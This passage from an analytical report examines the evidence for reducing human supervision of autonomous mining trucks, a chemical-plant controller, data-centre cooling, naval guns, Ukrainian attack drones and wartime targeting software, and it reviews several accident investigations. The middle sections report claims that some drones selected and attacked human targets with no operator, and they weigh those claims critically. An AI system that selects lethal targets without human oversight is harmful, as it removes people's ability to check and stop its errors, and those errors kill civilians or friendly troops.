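Counting by load makes this record look better than it is, because nobody is near the truck on most trips. Removing the driver also lowers the injury count, because a rollover can't hurt someone who isn't in the cab. This is a real safety gain, perhaps the main one, but it doesn't show that the software drives better than a person.

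The claim is also hard to reconcile with a 2014 collision at BHP's Jimblebar mine, where a driverless truck hit a crewed water cart and the cart's driver had minor injuries, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *SAFETY*. BHP used Caterpillar trucks there. In 2022, World Coal's *Caterpillar surpasses 5 billion t of material autonomously hauled* reported a narrower claim of zero lost-time injuries, which a minor injury wouldn't necessarily contradict. Caterpillar may not count the Jimblebar injury against its system, but readers would then need to know how it counts injuries.

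Mines already collect more useful figures. Under the Department of Mines and Petroleum's code *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a mine is supposed to report a machine that leaves its designated area through a malfunction, starts without an all-clear or fails to stop on command, but not one that merely fails to start. The rates of these events and of near misses, which mines may also have to report, would be much more informative about the system than tonnes if measured per truck-hour.

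Neither manufacturer appears to publish how many trucks each controller supervises or how often a truck needs help. Suppose a controller has 30 trucks, and each needs three minutes of attention every two hours. That takes 45 minutes of every hour, or 75% of the controller's time, slightly more than the 70% limit that Cummings and Guerlain proposed. If rain doubles the number of calls, the controller can't keep up, but the trucks can wait on a road where no outside traffic will hit them. The mine loses output while they wait, so it has a commercial reason to employ enough controllers, as a warehouse does for its picking arms.

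### What the codes ask for when the zone grows

Western Australia's code treats the introduction of autonomous machines at an operating mine as a "substantial change" and says that the mine should submit an addendum to its project management plan. The code has no separate procedure for extending an autonomous area. It advises companies to start small and build up gradually, and says that the controls should make the operation at least as safe as a conventional one, even if communications fail.

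For later extensions of the autonomous zone, the mine has to rely on the code's general provisions about change. For example, the mine might add a dump whose access road contractors also use to reach a workshop. Under the code, the mine's risk register needs to list the locations of autonomous areas. The mine should check the survey data, control who enters and reconsider how crewed and driverless vehicles share the road. It must also have a system to consult the workers affected and retrain them as necessary. But the code doesn't set a minimum period of trouble-free running in the existing zone before the mine may extend it.

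The code doesn't apply to remote operations centres, although the project management plan has to describe the central control room. A mine could therefore double the area and the number of trucks assigned to one controller in Perth without breaching any specific limit in the code. The code is based on a 1994 act that the state has since replaced, but the current regulator still publishes the code on a page last updated in February 2025 (WorkSafe WA's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*).

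ISO 17757 requires a documented risk assessment and a way to control movement between the autonomous zone and other areas. The 2017 edition puts its example of change management for mines in an informative annex, so the example is advisory. ISO confirmed the current edition, *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), in 2024.

The New South Wales guideline gives the most direct warning about the "temptation to expand the scope" of autonomous machines without proper risk management, which can weaken existing controls and hide the need for new ones. It calls for change management for hardware and software throughout a machine's life. Like the other documents, it lets the mine decide how much evidence is needed.

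The agreement between these documents is weaker support than it seems because they share a source. The international mining guidelines group based its guideline on Western Australia's code, according to the Department of Mines and Petroleum's *DMP code to guide global safety*, and the ISO committee drew on the same working group.

### Driverless trains

Western Australia's code also excludes trains, although Rio Tinto's driverless ore trains are among the largest autonomous machines in the state. The company made its first driverless delivery in July 2018, when a train carried about 28,000 tonnes of ore over 280 kilometres while operators monitored it from Perth. It has since extended the system to its Pilbara network of about 1,700 kilometres of track.

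Rails remove the need to steer, and signalling keeps trains apart, so a train needs much less perception than a truck. But nobody can fence off 1,700 kilometres completely, and the railway crosses public roads. A loaded train travelling at 20 metres a second and braking at 0.2 metres per second squared needs a kilometre to stop, so a locomotive camera that spots a car on a crossing 300 metres ahead would be of little use. The crossing has to warn motorists, and preferably detect a stuck vehicle early enough to stop the train. Rio Tinto doesn't appear to have published how often its remote staff intervene, so the distance its trains have covered is weak evidence of how much they depend on those staff.

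### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

An autonomous system in a process plant doesn't move, and it can act only through the valves and pumps that engineers connect to it. The best-documented case is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, which the chemical company JSR owned during the trial and ENEOS Materials owns now. The column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, by separating it from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature.

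Most of the process already ran automatically. A standard PID controller corrects a value such as temperature according to how far it is from its target, and advanced process control uses a mathematical model to set those targets. Neither could adequately control two of the column's valves, so operators adjusted them about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. They had to keep the liquid at the right level while using as much waste heat and as little steam as possible. Rain or snow could upset this balance by suddenly cooling the air.

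Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, offered to try reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions score best. It had developed the algorithm with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in 2018 and tested it on a set of three water tanks and then on a simulated plant. The project at Yokkaichi began in August 2020 and went through four stages:

- **Simulation.** The engineers built a model of the plant, and the controller learned by practising on it.
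- **Checks against data.** The engineers examined what the controller would have done with past operating data, especially when problems had occurred, and then with live data. If its behaviour was hard to explain, they went back to training.
- **Advice.** For six months, operators reviewed the controller's proposals and typed in the settings they accepted.
- **Direct control.** The controller set the valves itself, but only within fixed limits. The plant's alarms and interlocks, which block dangerous operations, stayed active. Operators could switch the controller off and return to normal operation.

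Yokogawa (2022) reports that the controller ran the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without anyone taking over, and that all the product met the standard. The operators would otherwise have made about 3,400 rounds of adjustments.

According to an interview in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. They had time to phone because the column changes slowly. If they had stopped the AI first and phoned afterwards, the record would include several takeovers from the same controller. The plant could also measure the butadiene, which is better evidence of how well the controller worked than the absence of takeovers.

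Even taken at face value, 840 hours without a takeover only rule out a takeover rate above about one every 12 days. The trial covered only five weeks of winter, so a longer run was needed to show whether the controller could handle summer.

Yokogawa installed a more stable version in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. Over the following year the plant went through a seasonal temperature range of about 40°C and daily changes in its raw material. The column stayed stable and used about 40% less steam than under manual control. The companies announced in March 2023 that they had formally adopted the controller (Yokogawa (2023)). The year of operation is much stronger evidence than the 35 days because it covered the conditions that make the column hard to run. But the 40% saving is relative to people adjusting two valves every 15 minutes, so a better conventional controller, if anyone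 could build one, might have saved some of the same steam.

In 2026 Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said that the controller had run for more than four years without problems caused by the model. Four years is about 35,000 hours, minus shutdowns, and the upper bound on the rate of such problems would be roughly one every 16 months. Yokogawa sponsored the article reporting his talk, and ENEOS decides which problems to attribute to the model, but a chemical company has little reason to keep a controller that spoils its product.

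In the interview, members of the production team said that the operators were a little nervous at first but had become comfortable leaving the valves to the AI since the trial. The team put the AI's reliability at "100%". Confidence like that can lead people to check less, as it did with Parasuraman's participants. The operators also get less practice with the two valves, as Bainbridge warned. Regular periods of manual control would help with both problems, though they would use some extra steam.

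The plant has a sensible plan for updates. The next model is meant to keep the liquid within about 2% of the target level instead of 5%, and the plant will go back to the current model if the new one does worse. A mine that has redesigned its roads around driverless trucks can't reverse the change nearly as easily.

### From advice to control in Google's data centres

In 2016 Google's AI company DeepMind described a similar approach to cooling data centres. Its system had learned from years of sensor readings how pumps, chillers and cooling towers affect a data centre's energy use. The system recommended settings, and staff applied them. DeepMind reported that the energy used for cooling fell by up to 40%.

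The staff found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. In 2018 DeepMind announced that a new version controlled the cooling directly. It worked in a five-minute cycle:

1. The system in the cloud receives a snapshot from thousands of sensors.
2. It predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and discards those about which it is not confident enough.
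3. It picks the combination that should use the least energy within a set of safety limits.
4. The data centre's own control system checks the instructions against limits that the local operators have set, and only then carries them out.

If something goes wrong, the data centre returns to its ordinary rules, and operators can take back control whenever they want. The two checks are separate, so a mistake in the cloud system's copy of the limits needn't affect the local copy. Both checks would fail, however, if they relied on the same faulty thermometer.

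DeepMind's published accounts show that the task and equipment stayed much the same between 2016 and 2018, but the person went from approving each action to watching the system with the power to veto its actions, and the local check took over part of the approval. Savings rose from about 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months, as the system gathered data. DeepMind had kept the system within a narrower range than the equipment allowed and accepted smaller savings as a result. An operator who wants to reduce supervision elsewhere could also start with tight limits and widen them one at a time.

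Results from one site don't automatically carry over to the next. In 2022 Jerry Luo and colleagues at DeepMind and Google reported tests with the building equipment company Trane in two commercial buildings, where a learned controller cut energy use by about 9% and 13%. These lower figures don't necessarily mean that the controller was worse, because the baselines differ, but each building needed its own limits and trial. Google has published little about how the data-centre system has performed since 2018, so ENEOS's 2026 account is the better evidence that such control lasts.

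### What happens when the enclosure fails

These sites are usually taken to show that a machine can work without general competence if its operating area is enclosed. A haul truck doesn't need to interpret a cyclist's hand signals if cyclists can't enter the site. The records mostly support this, but they also show how much the machine then depends on things outside it.

Suppose that crewed vehicles enter an autonomous zone 200 times a day, and that one in 10,000 has a dead transmitter. An untracked vehicle then enters about every 50 days. If each one crosses the path of a truck once, and the truck's own sensors miss it one time in 100, there is a collision about every 14 years. If careless gate checks raise the share of untracked vehicles to one in 1,000, there is a collision about every 16 months. The trucks, their software and their controllers are the same in both cases, and the intervention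 rate might not change.

Western Australia's code lists many other ways for the enclosure to fail. Someone may forget to update the survey, so the map shows a road where there is now an edge. Rain can make a truck slide off a correctly planned path. A worker may restart a truck remotely without a clear view of its surroundings. A radio failure is easier to deal with, because the trucks can stop when they lose contact.

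A plant's enclosure consists of its limits, interlocks and the range of conditions the controller has learned from. It can fail without anyone entering. If the column's level gauge sticks at the correct reading, the controller may let the column fill up, and an interlock will help only if it uses another gauge. The runtime monitors on test aircraft have the same weakness. ENEOS's staff would also like to use the AI in the polymerisation process downstream, which they expect to be difficult. Four good years on the column are a reason to try it, but the new process would need its own simulator, months of advice and limits.

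Mines and plants can reduce the supervision of each machine if they supervise the enclosed area where the machines work instead. People still have to test the transmitters, resurvey the roads after a blast and calibrate the gauges, so a company that counts only control-room staff will overstate how much labour it has saved. If it later cuts the crew that checks the gates and maps, it reduces supervision again and needs new evidence to justify the cut, even though the trucks haven't changed.

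## The record of autonomous weapons in combat

An army can't control who enters a battlefield the way a mining company can control who enters the area where its trucks work. The open sea around a warship is the closest military equivalent to an enclosed site, and navies have let weapons fire by themselves there for decades. Drones have brought some of the same functions to land, where targets are harder to identify and few people count the mistakes.

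### Guns and missiles that defend ships

The Phalanx gun entered service in 1980. The National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) reports that the original version was completely autonomous and that the Navy later connected it to wider ship defence systems. According to a General Dynamics brochure (2017), the gun searches for targets, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and checks whether it has destroyed them. The crew can also use a manual mode, in which the gun finds a target but fires only on a sailor's order.

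Aegis, which links a ship's radar to its longer-range missiles, has more settings. Peter Singer listed four in *Wired for War* (2009):

- Semi-automatic: the crew works with the system to judge when to fire and at what.
- Automatic special: the crew sets priorities, such as bombers before fighters, and the computer decides how to carry them out.
- Automatic: the system informs the crew but works without them.
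- Casualty: the system does whatever it calculates will best protect the ship.

The captain is responsible for the choice. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, explains in *Army of None* (2018) that the crew controls automatic fire largely in advance, through rules about which radar tracks the system may engage.

The main argument for automatic fire is the lack of time. Because of the Earth's curvature, a radar 20 metres above the water can't detect a missile flying at 5 metres until it is about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, the missile arrives in about 90 seconds, and at twice the speed of sound in about 40. An Aegis crew might still have time to approve a shot. But Phalanx engages at about a mile, when the slower missile is five seconds away and the faster one a little over two. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), an article for the US Navy, describes such guns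 as designed to respond faster than people can.

National Security Journal's *The U.S. Navy's Last Line of Defense Is an Autonomous Gun* describes how a Phalanx gun destroyed a Houthi missile that had come within a mile of an American destroyer in the Red Sea. The Navy doesn't appear to have disclosed which mode the gun was in, but a separate order to fire would have used up much of the time left before impact.

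The case for firing automatically at anti-ship missiles depends on two things besides their speed. Radar can distinguish them fairly easily, since few other objects fly fast and low straight at a warship, and the gun's short range limits the danger to whatever is close to the ship. These conditions hold less well for some targets on General Dynamics's list, which includes helicopters and small boats. A fishing boat may approach a warship by mistake, and the warship's crew has much longer than five seconds to find out whether it is a threat.

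In the 1991 Gulf War, the Phalanx gun on the frigate USS Jarrett was in automatic mode when it mistakenly fired at chaff, a cloud of metal strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released to confuse an incoming missile. Several rounds hit the Missouri. On land, Patriot missile batteries, which were also built to react quickly to threats from the air, shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

The Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s, searches for enemy radars and dives into them. Its targets are still a narrow class, but it is no longer confined to a small area. Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. A radar's signal is distinctive, but it doesn't indicate whether the radar is in an empty field or beside a hospital.

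### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Most of the small attack drones in Ukraine carry a camera, and a pilot flies them by video. Terminal guidance automates the last part of the flight. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes how this works on the VGI-9, a widely used guidance system:

1. The pilot enters a code to enable targeting and flies the drone towards the enemy.
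2. If jamming disrupts the link on the way, the pilot switches on a cruise control that holds altitude, speed and direction until the drone is through.
3. The pilot finds a target on the video and locks on to it.
4. The software steers the drone into the target. The pilot can adjust the aim slightly if the link still works.

A person therefore selects the target, and the Pentagon would class such a drone as semi-autonomous. Russian developers describe their Tyuvik drone the same way, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

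The longer a drone flies after its pilot locks on to a target, the more the situation can change. Portable jammers typically protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres, which a drone flying at 20 metres a second crosses in 10 to 15 seconds. If the pilot locks on from a kilometre away, the drone takes 50 seconds to reach the target. In that time a truck can drive into a village or a soldier can try to surrender, and a pilot without a link can't call off the attack.

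The software may also lose the target. Older versions followed a patch of pixels, which could change when a vehicle drove into shade. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law sells a guidance module for about $70, told the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* that the company's newer software recognises the object itself. He supplied one of the three sets of hit rates in the table.

| Who gave the figure | Without guidance | With guidance |
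|---|---|---|
| Front-line operators, to CSIS | 10–15% for most missions, 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | – |
| Military and company interviewees, to CSIS | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| Azhnyuk, from one brigade's preliminary results, to the Kyiv Independent | 20% | 80% |

None of these figures comes from a published trial. CSIS also interviewed Azhnyuk, so the second and third rows may partly repeat the same claim. CSIS adds that guided drones need one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine, but this isn't separate confirmation because the attempts could have been calculated from the hit rates. A 75% rate implies 1.3 drones per hit, and a 12% rate implies about eight.

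The hit rate also depends on whether a unit counts every drone it launches or only those that lock on. Suppose it launches 100 guided drones, 60 get close enough to lock on, and 45 hit. The hit rate is 75% of the drones that locked on, but 45% of those launched. A 45% rate would still be a large improvement for a novice, but a highly skilled pilot might do as well without guidance.

A pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade told Euromaidan Press that his unit had tested AI targeting and that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with moving vehicles. This is only one pilot's account, but unlike Azhnyuk he has no commercial interest in the technology. Guidance probably raises the hit rate, because it removes a known cause of failure, the loss of the link in the last few hundred metres. The size of the improvement is much less certain. A brigade could measure it by randomly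 choosing which missions get guided drones and recording the result of every launch.

"Hit" is also used loosely here. According to CSIS, operators expect a strike within a "reasonable" radius, which may disable a tank without destroying it. None of the figures includes how often a drone hit the wrong object. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of that year's total. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, estimated in Breaking Defense (2025) that Ukraine wanted the share to reach at least half in 2025, or about a million drones. If the software switched to the wrong object in one flight in 1,000, a million flights would produce 1,000 such errors.

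### Three weapons that may have chosen their own targets

The best-known claim that autonomous weapons were used in combat comes from United Nations (2021), the report of an expert panel that monitored the arms embargo on Libya. In 2020, forces allied with the government in Tripoli drove back the troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. The panel wrote that drones "hunted down and remotely engaged" his convoys and retreating soldiers. It described the drones as uncrewed combat aircraft "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter from the Turkish company STM. It added that the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to the operator.

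The panel documented the arrival of Kargu-2s, listing Turkey as responsible for a transfer it identified on 27 May 2020. The evidence that a Kargu-2 chose a human target is far weaker. A drone attacking without a data link could be using terminal guidance to hit a target that a person had selected. The panel's phrase "fire, forget and find" suggests that the drone searched for targets itself, but the passage describes no particular attack and no victim.

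Later readers have made the passage sound more definite than it is. A commentary in the ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* rightly points out that the panel never stated outright that unsupervised robots had killed people. But it also applies a sentence about "significant casualties" to Haftar's forces, although in the UN text that sentence seems to refer to their Pantsir air-defence vehicles.

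In the Aviation Week article *UN*, Trimble traced the Kargu-2 claim to a footnote that cites a single confidential source. The footnote follows a sentence about the jamming of Haftar's own drones, so it might support only that sentence and not the Kargu-2 claim.

STM disputes that the Kargu-2 acted autonomously in Libya and says a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes. Trimble found that the company's website described an autonomous mode in which AI identifies the target. Both could be true if the drone had this mode but nobody used it. Zak Kallenborn, a researcher who drew attention to the case, acknowledged in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021) that nobody knew whether the weapon had attacked people autonomously.

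A more recent case is Russia's V2U drone. Just Security relays a Ukrainian intelligence account that Russia deployed it in February 2025 and that it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. Ukrainian intelligence has reason to describe the drone accurately, because Ukrainian troops have to defend against it, but it also has reason to portray Russia as reckless.

Wreckage can show that a drone had a camera, a powerful processor and no working radio, but it is much harder to establish what the crew had set the drone to look for. The Kyiv Independent describes a Ukrainian training exercise in which a reconnaissance drone photographed a particular car from several angles, and an attack drone then used the pictures to find that car alone. A person had chosen the target. After a crash, a V2U given pictures of a specific target could look much the same as one set to attack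 any vehicle.

The third claim comes from the side that says it used the weapon. In June 2026 the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist about a test near Chasiv Yar in 2024. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers*, the operators launched ten drones in a mode with no connection or video. Kokhanovskyy said the drones would kill everything they saw. Human-piloted drones later inspected the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

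If this is accurate, the machines selected their targets. Kokhanovskyy's account is more specific than the UN passage, and it is awkward for his country, which prohibits AI from controlling the final stage of an attack on people. But he develops drones, and a story about a weapon that kills everything it sees could help sell them. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test.

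Ten drones apparently hit about three targets, so the other seven may have missed, crashed or attacked something that the inspection didn't find. Since nobody watched the attack, it's also unclear from the soldiers' deaths whether the drones could have recognised someone they should have spared. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that drone software could distinguish a tank from a person, but not a soldier from a civilian or a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one.

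### The Altius and supervision as a setting

Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out whole missions alone, but in a 2023 US Army exercise a person had to approve each strike. *Anduril Demonstrates Lattice for Mission Autonomy at US Army EDGE23 Exercise* (Unmanned Systems Technology, 2023) reports that the Lattice software sent out two of the drones, one to observe and one to attack, to search for the source of a radar signal. After they identified an air-defence site, a soldier marked it as hostile and authorised the strike. Without a further order, the software then sent the observation drone to inspect the damage.

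If the drone has the abilities that Anduril describes, it could fly the last part of the route without the soldier's approval. An army could then remove the approval requirement by changing a setting or an order, perhaps within hours and without replacing any equipment.

A good strike record under human approval doesn't show how well a weapon would perform without it, because the record leaves out the bad targets that operators refused. In the same way, a truck's supervised safety record leaves out the crashes that its safety driver prevented. An army that wanted to drop the approval step would need to know how many proposed targets its operators had rejected, and why.

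There is little evidence of how well the Altius works in combat, even under human supervision. The US government has bought hundreds of the attack version for Ukraine, according to OODA Loop. European Security & Defence's *Anduril LMs to Ukraine* (2025) reports a further British order worth nearly £30 million. These orders show that governments expected the drone to be useful, but they are not evidence of its performance. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that some Ukrainian soldiers had found that their Altius drones crashed and missed targets, and had stopped using them in 2024. Requiring human approval at the end of a mission does not prevent a drone from failing earlier in the flight.

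### What approval meant in the war with Iran

The public evidence from the 2026 war with Iran concerns software that helps people choose targets, not weapons that attack without permission. Bloomberg reported, in an article carried by NDTV, that US forces used Anthropic's AI tools in their Iran operations. According to Small Wars Journal, AI in current American practice may help detect, identify and rank targets, while a person makes the final decision. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

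The US military does not appear to have disclosed how many targets the software proposed, how long officers spent on each, or how many they rejected. Without these figures, human approval could mean anything from an hour's work by several analysts to a few seconds' glance at a screen.

When software proposes targets faster, wrong strikes can rise faster than the number of targets, even if a person approves every one. Suppose that 2% of proposed targets are wrong. If officers review 100 a day and catch 80% of the errors, they approve about two wrong targets every five days. If the software proposes 500 a day and the same officers, with a fifth of the time for each, catch only 40% of the errors, they approve six wrong targets every day. The number of targets has risen fivefold, but the number of wrong strikes has risen fifteenfold. These catch rates are invented, but the Pentagon does expect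 AI to increase the tempo of operations, according to its new targeting doctrine.

More time to review a proposed target helps only if the officer can check it against an independent source. A strike in the city of Minab hit an elementary school beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon announced an investigation. Bloomberg's account does not attribute the choice of the school to AI, and the strike could have had other causes, such as a weapon that missed the base. But if a database listed a school as part of a neighbouring base, software that used the database would propose the school as a target, and an officer who checked the same database would find the same error.

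Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation could help here, for instance by comparing targets with public maps and flagging anomalies for a person to examine. This is a good use of AI because it gives the officer an independent source and a reason to look again. It would be less useful if the officer started treating the absence of a flag as clearance to strike, as we would expect from automation bias.

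If officers approve 99% of the software's proposed targets, the software may be excellent or the officers may have stopped checking, and the rejection rate alone can't show which. A military could find out by having a second team, with more time and other sources, review a random sample of approved targets before the strikes. It could publish the error rate without revealing the targets.

### Jamming as a reason for less supervision

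In Ukraine, jamming is the main pressure to reduce human supervision of drones. Both armies use jammers and sometimes cut off their own drones. Long-range Ukrainian drones must also cross a strip of jamming about 60 kilometres wide along the border. CSIS lists other problems with remote piloting, such as hills that block the signal and delays of two to three seconds.

When a drone loses its link to the pilot, it can fly home or continue until the connection returns, as IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes. It can also finish an attack on a target the pilot has already chosen. The drone does not decide whom to attack in any of these cases. The important step is for an army to let a drone search for a target itself when the link drops before the pilot has found one.

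Suppose jamming cuts off 60 of 100 drones before their pilots can lock on. If the army requires a human to choose each target, it can use only the other 40. If it lets the 60 search by themselves and half of them hit something, the commander gains 30 strikes on the first day. Perhaps three of the 30 hit civilians or friendly troops. The commander would see the extra strikes at once but, with no video, might never hear of the mistakes, and so could sincerely conclude that the drones work well.

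Small Wars Journal warns that commanders may come to see unsupervised attacks as a practical necessity before anyone formally approves them. It adds that weapons without a data link may leave no video or operator log, which makes unlawful attacks harder to prove and easier to deny. In Ukraine, officials at the event where Kokhanovskyy spoke said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies.

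Jamming is a good reason to want a drone that can act alone, but it is not evidence that the drone chooses its targets well. The jammed front line is also a poor place to collect that evidence, because the drones can't send back their results. An army could instead fly them over its own ranges, with the radio off and a recorder aboard, among dummy soldiers, civilian cars and ambulances, and count what they would have attacked.

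Another way to counter jamming is to preserve the link between operator and drone. Some drones on both sides trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect, and the pilot from the 110th Brigade expected them to become more common. The cable adds weight and limits the drone's range, but the operator can see the target until impact and can still turn the drone away.

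## Accident investigations

A pilot who can still divert a drone will do so only if they notice in time that something looks wrong. Operating records mostly count outcomes, so they rarely show whether supervisors noticed a problem. Accident investigators can often establish what the screen showed, what people believed and how many seconds they had to act. Official inquiries cover most of the cases below, but for the TuSimple truck and the US Navy's drone boats, the public must rely on journalists and the company's own account.

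### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. Like the Phalanx gun, Patriot can fire either on an operator's order or automatically.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to a base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the board of inquiry, Patriot classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The classification criteria were very broad because they were based on missiles worldwide rather than the known threat from Iraq.

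The crew saw the symbol for a missile coming straight at them. The system sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had lost power without warning the pilot or navigator. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. As a result, the crew knew little about what else was in the sky.

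The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The board concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and if the original classification had been correct, waiting could have killed them.

According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), Patriot batteries stayed in automatic mode after the loss of the Tornado but kept their launchers on standby, which prevented them from firing. Commanders apparently wanted a second look before the next shot. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years.

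Less than two weeks later, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher fires. The missile flew towards the false target, and its seeker picked up a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The officer either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure, and then had only the missile's flight time to abort. Under the standby rule, which had looked like a human approval step, the order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire.

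Afterwards, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The units fired no more missiles in that war. They also faced no more ballistic missiles, so the war did not show how much the rule would have weakened defence against them. Hawley says that ballistic missile attacks often leave too little time to ask for permission.

The Defense Science Board (2005) explained why Patriot, which worked well against missiles, was dangerous to friendly aircraft. The system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, at least eight of them successfully. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. Misclassifying only one sortie in 20,000 would have produced two false targets. Patriot's operating procedure was designed for heavy missile attacks, in which most tracks are hostile, so it suited these conditions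 badly.

The board recommended giving operators more control. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, argues that even more experienced crews probably could not have reduced the risk much, because they had so little time and information for deciding whether to overrule the system. The British findings suggest that lack of information was a more serious problem than lack of control in the Tornado case. A crew with full control but the same screen would still have seen the jet displayed as an incoming missile. With a working link to headquarters, the crew might have learned that a friendly jet was landing.

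### The TuSimple truck

On 6 April 2022, a truck belonging to TuSimple, an American developer of self-driving trucks, was travelling at 65 miles an hour on Interstate 10 in Tucson, Arizona. When the safety driver and test engineer tried to engage the automated system, the truck steered sharply left, crossed a lane and the shoulder, and hit a concrete barrier. Nobody was hurt, though a pickup was close by.

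According to an internal company report cited in The Wall Street Journal's *Self-Driving Truck Accident Draws Attention to Safety at TuSimple* (2022), nobody had properly rebooted the truck's system, which carried out a left-turn command that was two and a half minutes old. At 65 miles an hour, a truck covers about 2.7 miles in that time.

No public account mentions a display that could have shown the two people in the cab that the old command was still stored. They also had very little time, because a truck moving sideways at 3 metres a second crosses a lane in just over a second. *The TuSimple crash raises safety culture questions* (2022), a post on a blog about autonomous-vehicle safety, says the driver reacted as quickly as anyone could realistically hope.

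TuSimple told the US road safety regulator that human error caused the crash. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University disagreed, telling The Wall Street Journal that a driver should never be able to engage a system that isn't working, that a truck should ignore commands more than a couple of hundredths of a second old, and that no system should permit such a sharp turn at highway speed. Any of these safeguards would probably have prevented the crash, so "human error" explains little. The driver and engineer engaged the system too early, a mistake someone will eventually make, but the computer turned the wheel. FreightWaves' *Feds close probe into TuSimple autonomous truck crash* reports that the company later accepted that the computer and the driver shared responsibility.

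TuSimple grounded its fleet and added automatic checks that prevent the self-driving system from being engaged unless the whole system works. According to TuSimple (2023), the federal truck regulator closed its investigation in March 2023 without penalties. The regulator doesn't appear to have published its findings.

The company also argued that the crash fell outside federal reporting rules because the automated system had not been operating in the 30 seconds before impact. If regulators accepted this reading, crashes that happen while someone is switching a system on could be left out of the statistics.

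TuSimple's mileage gave little warning of the fault either. Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Looks into TuSimple Accident* (2022) quotes the company's statement that this was the first road incident for which it had been responsible in 7.2 million miles of testing. But this fault could appear only when somebody engaged the system. If that happened once every 100 miles, the testing included 72,000 engagements. One failure in that many engagements would put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about one in 15,000. At that upper bound, a fleet of 200 trucks that each engaged the system ten times a day would have such a failure about once a week.

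TuSimple had run trucks with nobody aboard before the crash. It had set a goal of 500 practice runs before its first driverless trip in December 2021 but completed fewer than half, according to people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal. The company said it had addressed all legitimate concerns before that trip. A target for practice runs offers little protection if managers can drop it when the launch date arrives.

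### Haul trucks in Western Australia

WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a night-shift collision between a driverless haul truck and a crewed water cart. The details match the 2014 collision at BHP's Jimblebar mine, though the regulator does not name the mine or give the date.

A controller told the truck to turn right at a junction and drive a loop to reach an excavator. The junction existed in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground. The driver of the water cart, coming the other way, had a screen that could show the truck's path but didn't realise the truck was about to turn. The truck was travelling at about 40 kilometres an hour and couldn't stop in time. If the cart was going at the same speed and its driver noticed the turn from 60 metres away, the driver had less than three seconds to react. The regulator blamed poor management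 of changes to the road layout.

DMIRS's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from the same regulator under an earlier name, describes a second case, which ended without injury. Two driverless trucks stopped after a communications trailer failed, and two workers went to recover them by hand. Everyone believed the trucks had lost contact and couldn't move.

In fact the trucks were still connected. They had stopped because the system was keeping a safety zone around nearby vehicles that had lost contact. Staff deactivated those vehicles one by one. When they switched off the last one, its zone disappeared and both trucks resumed their previous task. Each sounded its horn twice and drove forward as the workers were about to board. One worker climbed into the cab and took control, and the other got out of the way.

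Lights on the trucks showed which mode they were in, but the workers didn't look at them. DMIRS suggested that earlier communication problems may have made staff less wary. It told mines to review their boarding procedures, improve training and communications, and define states in which a truck is safe to approach. It listed the trucks' failure to detect a person about to board among the causes, but didn't require mines to add a sensor to detect this.

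After a driverless truck and an excavator collided at the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland, the state inspectorate found no equipment defects but advised mines to review how they restart after communications outages, Australia's Mining Monthly reported.

### Drone boats, a robot cell and a test car

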